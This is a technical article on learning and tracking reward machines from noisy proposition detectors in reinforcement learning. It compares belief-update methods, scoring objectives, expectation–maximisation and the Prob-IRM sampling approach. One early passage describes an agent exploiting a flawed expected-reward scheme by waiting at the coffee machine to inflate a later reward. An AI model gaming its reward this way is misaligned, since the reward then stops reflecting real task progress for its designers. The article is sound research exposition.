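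This drift affected one of Parac and colleagues' experiments. When the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, the machine their method had learned outperformed the correct, handwritten one. Their system ends an episode once at least half the belief is on terminal states, and belief drifted into u_A more slowly with the learned machine than with the handwritten one. A high return is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the true machine, because a different machine may work better with a flawed update. However, Parac and colleagues report that overcounting repeated readings had little practical effect in their experiments.

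The expected reward gives an agent a reason to exploit the error. Waiting on the coffee machine for two extra steps raises the belief that the agent has coffee to 0.96, which increases the reward for a later office detection from 0.31 to 0.46.

### Predicting the machine state directly

One way around the problem is to predict the machine's state from everything the agent has observed, without first deciding how probable each proposition is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, proposed this under the name Reward Machine State Modelling. In 2024, Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking a known machine:

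- Thresholding, which they call Naive, turns each prediction into a hard label and moves the machine accordingly.
- Independent belief updating applies the update above, treating the prediction at each step as separate evidence.
- Temporal dependency modelling trains a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, to output the belief over machine states.

They tested these methods in four domains. Gold Mining is the grid in which a robot cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. In Traffic Light, a car with only a forward-facing camera must fetch a package and return home, and the penalty for running a red light comes later. In Kitchen, a cleaning robot must leave the house with three chores done, but it cannot see which ones need doing until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car is told one of 18 possible colours and must touch the pillar of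 that colour, then enter a portal.

In the last three domains, Li and colleagues trained the networks on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, labelled with the true propositions and the true machine states. All three methods had the same data. In Gold Mining, they used a simpler fix than a recurrent network, updating the robot's belief only the first time it digs in a cell. That works in a small grid but not with continuous positions or images, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same thing twice.

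Temporal dependency modelling performed nearly as well as an agent with access to the true labels in all four domains. Thresholding and independent updating did well in some domains, but each failed completely in one of the partially observable ones. A recurrent agent that ignored the reward machine made little progress in any domain. On held-out episodes, temporal dependency modelling gave the true machine state a higher average log-probability than thresholding or independent updating did in every domain.

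In Traffic Light, the thresholding agent often ran the red light by reversing through the junction, where its camera could not see the light. It kept only a single guess at the machine's state, so it could not account for the chance that it had committed an offence. In Gold Mining, the independent-updating agent dug repeatedly in the same cell. In a cell with a 30 per cent chance of gold, its belief that it had found gold rose from 0.3 after one dig to 0.51 after two. The agent with the first-dig rule dug in several different cells, which does improve the odds of finding gold.

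In Kitchen, the independent-updating agent often stayed in the foyer. Each chore had some chance of being done already, and the update compounded that chance at every step until the agent believed the kitchen was clean. These agents trained on the true rewards, so the false belief earned them no reward and was only a misleading input.

Temporal dependency modelling is hard to use for inferring a machine because its training data must contain the true machine states, which a learner doesn't have while it is still looking for the machine. The network is also specific to one machine, so it would need retraining for each new candidate machine. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation even for a known machine, since some transitions may be too rare to learn from.

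### When true labels would change the best behaviour

Li and colleagues also ask whether an agent would behave differently if it could see the true labels. They treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives only clues about the underlying state, made up of the environment's state and the machine's state.

If the agent observes the environment's full state, seeing the true labels does not change the optimal behaviour, because the labels are a function of states and actions the agent has already seen. The gold-mining robot, for example, observes which cell it is in. Because the gold is always in the same cells, the robot can learn which cells contain it from enough rewarded and unrewarded trips.

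True labels can help when part of the environment is hidden. Li and colleagues prove this with an environment that has two hidden states, which give the agent the same observation. Each state is equally likely at the start and stays fixed for the whole episode. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and a second action gives a reward of 1 in the other. The only proposition is true in the first state and false in the other. An agent that sees the label knows which action to take from then on and can get a reward of 1 at every step, while an agent without the label can only guess and gets 0.5 on average.

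A related proof shows that the choice of detector never affects the optimal behaviour, because the detector's output is computed from observations the agent already has. A better detector only makes that behaviour easier to learn. The proof assumes unlimited memory and training. The experiments had neither, so the choice of detector still made a large difference to their results.

Li and colleagues call a tracking method consistent if, with some ideal detector, it would produce the correct belief after every history. All three methods are consistent when the environment is fully observable, but only temporal dependency modelling is consistent when part of it is hidden. Thresholding cannot represent a belief of one half, while independent updating can but fails when later observations resolve earlier uncertainty.

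Their counterexample uses a two-state machine that moves from its first state to its second when a proposition is true and never moves back. An uninformative first observation correctly leaves half the belief on each state. The next observation shows that the proposition was false all along, so all the belief should return to the first state, but independent updating cannot move it back, however good the detector is.

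### Adding a sensor model and a prior for each state

Parac and Ardon, working with Christos Ziakas and Alessandra Russo, describe an update that can return it in some cases. Their vision-language model reports a hard label, and the update accounts for how often the model is wrong. If R is the reported label and L the true one, they define

C(u, u′, R) = Σ_L P(L | u) × 1[δ(u, L) = u′] × P(R | L)

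This is the probability that the machine moves from u to u′ and the model reports R. They call the array of these values a transition–emission matrix. P(R | L) comes from each proposition's true-positive rate (its sensitivity) and false-positive rate (1 − specificity). P(L | u) is a prior over labels that depends on the machine's state. The new belief is

b_t(u′) = Σ_u b_{t−1}(u) C(u, u′, R_t) / Σ_{u″} Σ_u b_{t−1}(u) C(u, u″, R_t)

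Dividing by the total makes this a full application of Bayes' rule. Belief in a state falls if the reported label would be unlikely in that state, even when the machine has no transition out of it. In the independent update, a reading only moves belief along the machine's transitions.

The language model that writes the prior starts by sorting the propositions into lasting ones, such as "the drawer is open", and momentary ones, such as "the agent has just picked up a red object". For each machine state and lasting proposition, it then determines whether the proposition is true when the machine enters that state and whether a single action could change it. A false proposition gets probability 0 if it cannot change and a small probability ε if it could, with ε set to 0.005 in the robot-manipulation domain.

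The main tests of this update use OGBench-Scene, a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, a cube and two buttons that lock the drawer and the window. The precision and recall that Parac and Ardon report for "drawer open" imply a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of about 0.33. A tracker that treated every report as true would often record a closed drawer as open. The machine used with the full update also has states that record whether the drawer is unlocked. In the locked state, the prior probability of "drawer open" is 0, so a false report cannot advance the machine.

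Repeated errors can still mislead this update because it assumes that the model's errors are independent from step to step. Suppose the drawer is unlocked but closed, and the machine has a separate state for an open drawer. Five "open" reports in a row would push the belief in the open-drawer state above one half. If errors were independent, a closed drawer would produce such a run about 0.4 per cent of the time. These runs would be much more common if the model misread the same view in the same way each time. Parac and Ardon label only every tenth frame in this domain and interpolate between them, so one misread frame can affect several steps.

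They also extend the expected reward to machines that give reward for more than reaching the goal. For each state u, the agent keeps α_t(u), the expected total reward the machine has given so far if it is now in u. The reward at each step is the change in Σ_u b_t(u)α_t(u). Tracking α_t(u) matters in repeating tasks because the machine's current state does not show how many rounds the agent has completed. When all the belief is on one state at every step, this reward equals the machine's ordinary reward.

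### What the ablation measures

Parac and Ardon compared their full update with two simpler ones. Thresholded tracking takes the vision-language model's labels as correct, and independent updating keeps a belief but has no state-dependent prior. The table gives success rates on OGBench-Scene, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Thresholded tracking | Independent updating | Full update | True labels |
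|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The full update matched the true labels on three of the four tasks. Independent updating, which uses the probabilities without the prior, was no better than thresholding on any of them. In the other two domains, a grid world and a 3D room, the labels were accurate enough that all the methods performed about equally well.

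The full update used a machine with extra states, such as "unlocked", that the two simpler methods' machines lacked, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the update rule. Some of the gain on the first task may come from the more detailed machine. This is likely, because the window detector distinguishes poorly between open and closed. Its reported precision and recall imply that it outputs "open" on about 40 per cent of frames in which the window is open and 30 per cent of frames in which it is not. The lock detectors were right on at least 97 per cent of frames and probably provided much of the useful evidence.

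The result for closing and locking also depends on the learning algorithm. The results in the table are for Implicit Q-Learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Flow Q-Learning, another such algorithm, had a success rate of 0.92 on that task with the same labels and reward, but did worse on the two cube tasks, at 0.61 and 0.47.

A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison because every method used the same machine. Parac and Ardon took the true labels from the grid world and flipped each proposition with a fixed probability. In the Logic task, the agent must visit six objects, with red before blue and blue before green. In the Safety task, it must visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while avoiding triangles.

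| Task | Flip rate | Thresholded tracking | Independent updating | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Logic | 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Logic | 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Safety | 0.5% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Safety | 2% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Safety | 5% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

At a flip rate of 2 per cent, thresholded tracking got the machine's state wrong at some point in 46 per cent of Logic episodes. The full update performed best at every noise level, and its lead over thresholding grew with the noise. But the flips were independent, as the update assumes, so the test does not show how well the update works when the model repeats the same errors.

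Independent updating never succeeded on Logic at error rates of 2 per cent or above. Parac and Ardon attribute this to its flat prior, which spreads the belief over too many states. If "flat" means that each proposition is as likely true as false, a detector that errs 2 per cent of the time leaves a 2 per cent chance of the event at each step where it reports nothing. Over 47 such steps, the average episode length in the dataset, the chance that the event happened at least once reaches 61 per cent for each proposition. With a prior of 5 per cent, close to how often the agent stands on a red object, that chance would be about 5 per cent. Parac and colleagues' version of independent updating sets its priors from event frequencies, so it would probably have done better than this baseline.

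Parac and Ardon also tested the full update with the wrong true- and false-positive rates. On Logic with a true flip rate of 5 per cent, assuming half that rate gave a success rate of 0.54, about the same as the 0.52 with the correct rate. Assuming twice the true flip rate reduced success to zero, because the belief became too spread out for the agent to learn from. At a true flip rate of 2 per cent, neither mistake made much difference.

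In RM-VLM, a language model writes the reward machine from a description of the task rather than inferring it from traces. For the policy experiments above, experts wrote the machines, the propositions and the priors. The results therefore show how well an agent can track a machine it is given.

A learner that infers the machine has to run many candidate machines over the same traces. It can apply the independent update to any of them, because the update requires only the soft labels and the candidate's transitions. The state-dependent prior would need new values for every candidate, and a wrong candidate might have states that correspond to nothing in the environment, for which no sensible prior exists.

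## Scoring a candidate machine on uncertain traces

A learner compares candidate machines by how well each one fits the episodes seen so far. A candidate is usually valid for only some of the hard traces that a soft trace allows, so the learner needs a graded score.

### The probability of an outcome

Suppose an episode has n steps and a known outcome: goal, dead end or unfinished. The probability that a candidate machine M gives to that outcome is the total probability of the hard traces for which M is valid:

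p(M) = Σ P₁(L₁) × P₂(L₂) × … × P_n(L_n), summed over every hard trace ⟨L₁, …, L_n⟩ for which M is valid

Suppose a goal trace has a coffee probability of 0.40 at the first step, an office probability of 0.95 at the second, and zero for everything else. Four hard traces are possible: coffee then office (0.38), coffee alone (0.02), office alone (0.57) and neither (0.03). A machine that requires coffee and then the office reaches the goal only on the first, so the probability of the outcome under that machine is 0.38.

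Listing the hard traces soon becomes impossible as episodes get longer, and with OfficeWorld's eight propositions and 250 steps there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ of them. The belief update computes the same sum without listing them. If two hard traces bring the machine to the same state after t steps, the rest of the episode affects them identically, so the learner needs only their combined probability. At the end, the belief in u_A is the probability that the episode reached the goal, the belief in u_R is the probability that it reached a dead end, and the remainder is the probability that it is unfinished.

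Scoring takes about n × |U| × 2^|P| multiplications, or 256,000 for a four-state machine on that episode. If the machine's transitions mention only three propositions, the count drops to 8,000. *DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) uses the same matrix product to compute the probability that an automaton accepts a sequence of uncertain symbols, although its automata read one symbol per step rather than a set of propositions.

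A goal trace also shows that the task was still unfinished one step earlier. Parac and colleagues therefore rule out machines that enter u_A before the last label of a goal trace. In terms of beliefs, p(M) is then b_n(u_A) − b_{n−1}(u_A), so a machine that accepts everything at the first step scores zero on goal traces longer than one step.

### Three ways to combine episodes

Let p_i(M) be the probability that machine M assigns to the outcome of episode i. A learner can combine these probabilities across a set of episodes into a single score in several ways.

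The simplest score takes the most likely hard trace for each episode and counts how many of these traces M explains. When the propositions are independent, the most likely hard trace contains exactly the propositions with probabilities above 0.5 at each step, so this is the same as thresholding at 0.5. The chosen trace can still be very improbable. If eight detectors are each 99 per cent sure at each of 250 steps, that trace has a probability of about two in a billion.

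Expected consistency is the sum Σ w_i p_i(M), where w_i is the weight of episode i. If every weight is 1, this sum is the expected number of episodes that M explains.

The log-likelihood, Σ log p_i(M), is the logarithm of the product of all the p_i(M). If detector errors in different episodes are independent, that product is the probability that M is valid for every hidden trace. This score matches the original problem most closely, because the learner is looking for a machine that is valid for all of them.

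Expected consistency is easier for a symbolic solver to handle than the log-likelihood. It is a weighted sum over individual hard traces, so the solver can treat each trace as a separate weighted example. Parac and colleagues do this with examples sampled from the soft traces. The log-likelihood does not split up this way because the logarithm applies to each episode's total.

### Two machines and three episodes

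The choice of objective can change which machine scores best. In the table, machine A requires coffee and then the office, and machine B requires only the office. Probabilities not listed are zero.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: coffee 0.40, then office 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Goal: coffee 0.45, then office 0.90 | 0.405 | 0.90 |
| Unfinished: office 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Explained after thresholding at 0.5 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
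| Expected number explained | 1.785 | 1.95 |
| Likelihood (product) | 0.154 | 0.086 |
| Expected consistency, equal weight per outcome class | 1.393 | 1.025 |

Thresholding deletes the coffee from both goal traces and favours B. The expected number of traces explained also favours B, even though it uses every probability. So a learner that keeps the probabilities but combines them in the wrong way can still choose the same machine as thresholding.

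B has the higher sum because it gains 1.065 over A on the two goal traces and loses only 0.90 on the unfinished one. The likelihood is a product, so B's 0.10 on the unfinished trace cuts its score by a factor of ten. The two doubtful coffee readings reduce A's score less, multiplying it by 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18.

Giving each class of outcome the same total weight also favours A, because the single unfinished episode then counts as much as the two goals together. This result still depends on the probabilities, since with the same weights but thresholded labels, A and B tie, and a preference for smaller machines would select B.

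Parac and colleagues weight each example by 1/n_c, where n_c is the number of examples in its class. Without this weighting, their first learned machine for the Coffee task captured only the rule against stepping on decorations, because a random agent hits many more dead ends than goals. Weighting made learning faster and more stable.

The three episodes are weak evidence for A over B. The likelihood ratio is 1.8 to 1, so a learner that started by giving A and B equal probability would now give A a probability of 0.64.

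### Why the expected number can mislead

The expected number of episodes explained can favour the wrong machine, however much data the learner collects. Suppose A is the true machine, the detectors are calibrated, and many episodes look like the first goal trace, with coffee at 0.40 and office at 0.95. Then 38 per cent of them end in success and 62 per cent remain unfinished. Machine A explains an average of 0.38² + 0.62², or 0.53, of each episode, while a machine that never accepts anything explains 0.62 and so scores higher. Weighting the two classes equally would only produce a tie.

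Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Adding up probabilities is not proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.62 can raise their expected score by reporting 1. The logarithmic score is strictly proper. In the example, A averages −0.66 under it, B averages −1.88, and the machine that never accepts scores minus infinity.

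*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) identifies the logarithmic score as the only strictly proper scoring rule that is local, meaning the score depends only on the probability given to what happened. It also notes that different strictly proper rules can rank the same forecasts differently when none of the forecasts is perfect. This applies here because even the true machine gives imperfect forecasts if the detectors are miscalibrated or their errors repeat.

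The log-likelihood's weakness is its sensitivity to confident errors. Suppose the coffee detector had missed the coffee in the first goal trace and reported 0.0002, as in the earlier OfficeWorld calculation. A's likelihood would drop to 0.00008, while B's would remain at 0.086. The learner would need another 12 sets of the original three episodes before A's likelihood caught up with B's. If the detector reported exactly zero, A's likelihood would be zero, and no further episodes could raise it. The expected number would change much less, from 1.785 to 1.405. A learner that uses the likelihood should therefore set a minimum probability, unless its detectors' most extreme reports can be trusted.

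### Why every objective needs a penalty on size

A larger machine can reproduce a smaller one by leaving its extra states unused, so adding states never lowers the best available score. With thresholded labels, the tree that state merging starts from already fits the sample perfectly, as Xu and colleagues note, provided the traces don't contradict one another. Expected consistency and the likelihood have the same problem, because extra states let a machine fit accidental differences between successful and unsuccessful episodes.

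ILASP, the rule learner that Parac and colleagues use, minimises the length of the machine's rules plus the penalties for the examples the machine fails to explain. In one of their experiments, each edge between states adds 2 to the length and each condition on an edge adds 1, so A has a length of 6 and B a length of 3. Let W be the total penalty for failing every example, divided equally between goal and unfinished episodes. In the example above, A's expected penalty is 0.304W and B's is 0.488W. A therefore has the lower expected total only if W is above about 16.

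Parac and colleagues varied this total on the CoffeeMail task, in which the agent collects coffee and mail in either order before going to the office. Totals of 100 and 200 produced machines that were too simple to solve the task reliably. Higher totals gave better results on average, but with more variation. Their learner can use up to ten states from the start, whereas the usual practice is to add states one at a time until every example fits. With finite penalties, that kind of search would stop too early, because it could treat the remaining examples as noise.

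The learner can subtract a fixed penalty from the log-likelihood for each state in the machine. In the example, A's log-likelihood is higher than B's by log 1.8, or 0.59, but A has one more state, so B would score higher if the penalty per state were more than 0.59. The right penalty depends on how much data the learner has.

Counting states does not prevent all overfitting. For example, a machine with no more states than A could move to a second state on any first label, including an empty one, and then accept on "office". Its likelihood on the three episodes is 0.95 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.855, far above A's, but only because the unfinished episode happened to be one step shorter than the others. If we delete empty labels before scoring, the machine scores the same as A.

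### Hidden Markov models and expectation–maximisation

The likelihood of outcomes is closely related to older work on sequences. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random from step to step and produces the observations. In the standard version, the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Bengio and Frasconi, in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, let them depend on an input at each step, so that the model maps an input sequence to an output sequence.

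A reward machine with soft labels fits this description. The soft label is the input, the machine state is the hidden state, and the matrix T_t gives the transition probabilities for that step. The output is the episode's outcome, which the learner sees only at the end. Bengio and Frasconi allow for outputs that are seen only at the end, and train their model by maximising the probability of the known outputs given the inputs.

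They do so with expectation–maximisation, an algorithm for models with hidden variables. If the learner knew which states the machine had passed through, it could estimate each transition by counting. Since it does not, it alternates between estimating the hidden path and updating the transitions. The first step combines the belief b_t, which runs forward through the episode, with a quantity β_t(u) that runs backward. This is the probability of the observed outcome if the machine is in state u after t labels:

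β_{t−1}(u) = Σ_{u′} T_t(u, u′) β_t(u′)

The backward pass starts with 1 for states that match the outcome and 0 for the rest. The probability that the machine was in u and then read label L, given everything known about the episode, is

b_{t−1}(u) × P_t(L) × β_t(δ(u, L)) / p(M)

Under machine A, for example, the success of the first episode raises its probability of coffee from 0.40 to 1.

To learn the transitions as well, the algorithm needs a machine whose transitions have adjustable probabilities. Suppose the machine in u₀ moves to u₁ with probability a when it reads "coffee", and straight to u_A with probability g when it reads "office". In u₁, "office" always leads to u_A. Machine A has a = 1 and g = 0, while machine B has g = 1.

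At the starting values a = g = 0.5, the likelihood of the three episodes is 0.173. The first step of the algorithm attributes one third of the first success to the route through u₁ and two thirds to the direct route, and does similar calculations for the other episodes. The second step sets each probability to the expected number of moves divided by the expected number of opportunities. This gives a = 0.67 and g = 0.61, and the likelihood rises to 0.200.

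Repeating the two steps gives a = 1 and g ≈ 0.50, with a likelihood of 0.239. This is higher than the likelihood of either A or B, but the result is not a reward machine, because it accepts the office without coffee about half the time. Because the probabilities can lie between 0 and 1, uncertainty about the detectors can be fitted as randomness in the task. More episodes in which the agent reaches the office without coffee and does not succeed would push g towards 0.

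Bengio and Frasconi tested their method with exact inputs on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of binary strings. In most successful runs, the transition probabilities approached 0 or 1, which made the automaton easy to read off. On four of the grammars, every successful run classified all the test strings correctly. However, the algorithm only guarantees a local maximum, and on two of those four grammars just 10 per cent of runs learned to classify the training strings.

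Choosing the number of states by testing each size on 20 held-out strings gave the smallest possible number for four grammars, but eight instead of three for another and three instead of five for the last. Good prediction on held-out data therefore does not guarantee the right structure, even with perfect inputs.

*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022) applies Baum–Welch, the hidden Markov version of the algorithm, to reinforcement learning. The agent sees its position, the labels and the reward, but not its progress through the task. It first learns how its actions move it around the grid, then uses that model as the starting point for learning the grid and the task together, and finally extracts the automaton from the combined model. The learner needs an upper limit on the number of automaton states, not the exact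 number, because surplus states appear as duplicates.

The method learned automata with up to five states in grids of up to 5 by 5 cells. A SAT-based method timed out after 150,000 seconds on a five-state task in a 3 by 3 grid. The labels in these experiments were exact, so only the automaton's state was hidden.

### Deciding when to relearn

With soft labels, an episode rarely contradicts a machine outright, so Parac and colleagues measure the mismatch between the final belief and the true outcome. They use cross-entropy:

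error = −Σ_k v_k log ṽ_k

Here v has a 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the other two, and ṽ contains the final belief's probabilities for goal, dead end and unfinished. Only the true outcome's term remains, so the error is −log p_i(M). The average error over a set of episodes is therefore the negative log-likelihood per episode.

The learner looks for a new machine when the average error since the last revision exceeds a threshold β, set to 0.6. An average error of 0.6 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, for the true outcome. On the three episodes above, the average error is 0.62 for A and 0.82 for B, so either machine would trigger relearning, even if A were correct.

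The true machine has a positive average error whenever the detectors' outputs leave the outcome uncertain. A threshold below that error would make the learner keep searching for an improvement that does not exist. Parac and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a minimum number of episodes between revisions and by accepting a new machine only if its ILASP score is better than the current one's. With both measures, thresholds between 0 and 2 gave similar results on CoffeeMail.

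The test uses cross-entropy to determine when to search, but the search uses the weighted sum of penalties to choose which machine to keep. If all episodes had equal weight, B's error in the example would trigger a search, and the search could return B again. Weighting episodes by class brings the two objectives closer but does not make them equivalent.

Finite penalties also remove the guarantee that the learner will eventually stop revising. Parac and colleagues show this with a corridor in which the agent completes the task by reaching either end. They set the total penalty at 10 and the penalty for an edge at 6. Ignoring the less common end never adds a penalty of more than 5, so the learner never adds the second edge. Instead, it can switch between a machine for one end and a machine for the other, depending on which end has been more common. The cycle slows quickly because each switch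 needs a larger shift in the accumulated data. By the hundredth revision, the next one takes about 500 million more episodes.

### What outcomes cannot identify

No objective based on outcomes can distinguish two machines that give the same rewards on every label sequence the environment can produce. Xu and colleagues therefore guarantee only that their learner finds a machine equivalent to the true one on those sequences. In their driving experiment, the inferred machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every sequence that could occur. The guarantee also assumes very long episodes. For a grid with 108 cells and a four-state machine, their bound on episode length is about 3 × 10³³ steps, but episodes of 1,000 steps were enough in their office world.

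Events that always occur in a fixed order are the main difficulty, as when every route to the office passes the coffee machine. Abate and colleagues use a grid with a similar bottleneck to prove that a learner cannot, in general, verify that it has found the true automaton, even if it knows the environment and the combined model exactly. They choose the automaton that needs the fewest labels. To find it, they remove one label at a time and check that the observed outcomes still fit.

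That preference for simplicity can remove a real requirement. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their method would learn machine B when coffee always comes before the office, even if the task requires coffee.

With perfect labels, A and B fit such data equally well, and the only reason to prefer B is that it is smaller. Uncertain coffee detections make B fit better. If the probability of coffee is 0.65 in each of ten successful episodes, A's likelihood is 0.65¹⁰ (about 0.013) times B's.

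False office detections can have the opposite effect, and Parac and colleagues suggest that noise might sometimes help by breaking the fixed order. If the detector falsely gives the office a probability of 0.48 before the agent has coffee, B assigns only 0.52 to the fact that the episode continued, whereas A assigns 1. About two such false alarms would offset three successes with a coffee probability of 0.65. But this evidence for A comes from a poor prior. A detector model that accounted for the office being unreachable without coffee would give the office a probability of zero at those steps, and A would lose this advantage.

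Uneven detectors can also give a higher likelihood to a machine that requires an event unrelated to the task. Suppose the agent passed the mail between the coffee machine and the office in both goal episodes, and the mail detector reported 0.99 each time. A machine that requires mail and then the office would have a likelihood of 0.84, compared with 0.154 for A, because the mail detections are more certain. One unfinished episode with mail at 0.99, office at 0.95 and no coffee would reduce the mail machine's likelihood to 0.05 and leave A's unchanged. The agent can only produce such an episode if it can pass the mail and then reach the office without visiting the coffee machine.

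The problem is broader for a learner that watches another agent's behaviour. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* treats two machines, each with its own labelling function, as equivalent if their optimal policies choose the same actions after every history. The minimal machine is the one with the fewest states among those equivalent to each other.

Predicting labels as well as outcomes can provide more information. Toro Icarte and colleagues record which labels follow each combination of machine state and current label, and minimise the sum of log |N| over all steps, where N is the set of labels observed to follow that step's combination. This is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the next label when all the labels in N are equally probable. In the fixed-order version of the Coffee task, machine A would do better on this measure because the office label can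 only follow once the agent has coffee. But a machine that tracked the coffee would do equally well if coffee had no effect on the reward and the coffee machine stood on the only route to the office.

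## Sampling hard traces for symbolic search

A logic-programming learner such as ILASP takes hard traces as input, so a method that keeps the probabilities has to convert each soft trace into hard ones. Prob-IRM (Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines) does this by random sampling. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* introduced the method in 2024, and Parac and colleagues extended it in 2026. Prob-IRM samples ten hard traces for each episode, where thresholding produces one, and lets the learner leave some of them unexplained in exchange for a penalty.

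### From a soft trace to weighted examples

At each step, Prob-IRM samples every proposition separately, using its probability in the soft label. If the soft label is {coffee: 0.65, office: 0.01}, coffee enters the hard label with probability 0.65 and office with probability 0.01. Each pass through the episode produces one hard trace, so ten passes produce ten traces, each of which gets the episode's outcome.

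The method then compresses each hard trace in the usual way, so that ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {coffee}, {office}⟩ becomes ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩.

Prob-IRM also adds prefixes of successful traces as examples of unfinished ones. If ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ reached the goal, the task was still incomplete after ⟨{coffee}⟩, so that prefix is added as an unfinished trace. These prefixes steer the search away from machines that accept too many traces. For example, if one sample of a successful episode is ⟨{office}, {coffee}, {office}⟩, its prefix ⟨{office}⟩ counts against a machine that accepts on the office alone.

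Many of the samples are identical. Prob-IRM keeps one copy of each distinct trace and multiplies its penalty by k/n_c, where k is the number of copies and n_c is the number of examples with the same outcome.

Take again the three episodes used to compare machine A (coffee, then the office) with machine B (the office alone): two goals with doubtful coffee detections and one unfinished visit to the office. Leaving prefixes aside, ten samples from each episode give these examples on average:

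| Outcome | Hard trace | Average copies | Share of the outcome's weight | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ | 7.85 | 39.25% | valid | valid |
| Goal | ⟨{office}⟩ | 10.65 | 53.25% | not valid | valid |
| Goal | ⟨{coffee}⟩ | 0.65 | 3.25% | not valid | not valid |
| Goal | empty | 0.85 | 4.25% | not valid | not valid |
| Unfinished | ⟨{office}⟩ | 9 | 90% | valid | not valid |
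| Unfinished | empty | 1 | 10% | valid | valid |

The trace ⟨{office}⟩ appears both as a goal and as unfinished, so a learner that had to fit every example would find no machine. This learner can leave one of the two examples unexplained, and the weights determine which. Machine A explains 39.25 per cent of the goal weight and all of the unfinished weight, for a total of 1.393. Machine B explains 92.5 per cent of the goal weight and 10 per cent of the unfinished weight, for a total of 1.025.

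### Why the counts estimate expected consistency

Those totals equal the expected consistency of the two machines when each outcome has the same weight. The reason is that the coin flips produce the hard trace ⟨L₁, …, L_n⟩ with probability P₁(L₁) × … × P_n(L_n), and p_i(M) is the sum of exactly these products over the traces for which M is valid. A single sample from episode i is therefore valid under M with probability p_i(M). With m samples, the fraction

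p̂_i(M) = (1/m) Σ_j 1[M is valid for sample j of episode i]

equals p_i(M) on average. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that it replaces an exact sum with an average over random draws. Adding up w_i p̂_i(M) over the episodes gives an estimate of expected consistency. Merging duplicates doesn't change the sum, because a machine is either valid for all k copies of a trace or for none of them.

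Ten samples give a poor estimate of p_i(M) for a single episode. If the true value is 0.38, the standard error is about 0.15. Averaging over 1,000 similar episodes reduces the error to 0.005, but averaging over five reduces it only to 0.07, so the estimate is still poor for a kind of success that the agent has achieved only a few times.

The estimate also departs from expected consistency in ways that more data does not fix. Parac and colleagues scale the penalties to a total of 3,200 and discard every example whose penalty is below 2. If the three outcomes share the total equally, a hard trace is kept only if it accounts for at least about 0.19 per cent of the examples with its outcome. This cutoff keeps the solver's task manageable and removes freak samples, but it also discards most of the evidence in episodes with many uncertain events. An episode with 20 detections at 0.8 each allows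 about a million hard traces, and the likeliest has a probability of only about 1 per cent. The others together hold nearly all the probability, and the belief update would include them, but each may be too rare to keep here.

Independent coin flips also share the belief update's mistake of counting repeated readings from one place as separate evidence.

ILASP can also take uncertain examples without sampling. Parac and colleagues mention an earlier system that combines the detectors' confidences into one penalty for each example, using t-norms, operators that extend "and" to degrees of truth. Prob-IRM instead gives every sample the same weight before it adjusts for the outcome, and likely traces gain weight because they are sampled more often.

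### The scoring rule

ILASP looks for the machine that minimises

score(M) = length(M) + Σ penalty(λ), summed over the examples λ for which M is not valid

penalty(λ) = s × (k(λ) + 0.25 × k′(λ)) / n_c

where length(M) measures the size of the machine's rules, k(λ) is the number of sampled copies of λ, k′(λ) is the number of copies generated from the current machine, and s is the factor that brings the total penalty to 3,200. The detectors' probabilities enter only through the sampling that produces these examples. ILASP itself never handles a soft label.

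### Examples from the current machine

The count k′ addresses a problem that appears once the agent is trained. The agent then takes nearly the same route every time, so almost all its recent traces are successes along one path. It rarely visits the office without coffee, but the unfinished trace ⟨{office}⟩ from such a visit is what rules out machine B. If labels are perfect, one such trace from early in training is enough, because the learner must fit every trace it has stored. A learner with finite penalties cannot tell a rare trace from a detection error and may accept a machine that does not fit it.

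Parac and colleagues therefore generate extra examples from the machine the agent is using. They list every path from u₀ to u_A or u_R, take every subsequence of each path, and turn each subsequence into a trace that contains only the propositions it requires. They run the machine on each trace to find its outcome. Machine A has one path, coffee then office, which yields ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ as a goal trace and ⟨{coffee}⟩ and ⟨{office}⟩ as unfinished traces.

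This preserves what the learner has already inferred, including its mistakes. If the current machine is B, it generates ⟨{office}⟩ as a goal example, which counts as evidence for B even though it came from no episode. Giving these examples a quarter of the weight of sampled ones limits the effect. Parac and colleagues compared learning with and without the generated examples in only one task, a four-colour sequence at a detector confidence of 0.8, where the examples made learning considerably faster.

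### Acting and relearning

Prob-IRM begins with a machine that never leaves its initial state, so at first the agent has no information about the task's structure. The agent's policy is a neural network trained with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent updates the policy after each batch of episodes, and ILASP searches again if the average cross-entropy error is above the threshold.

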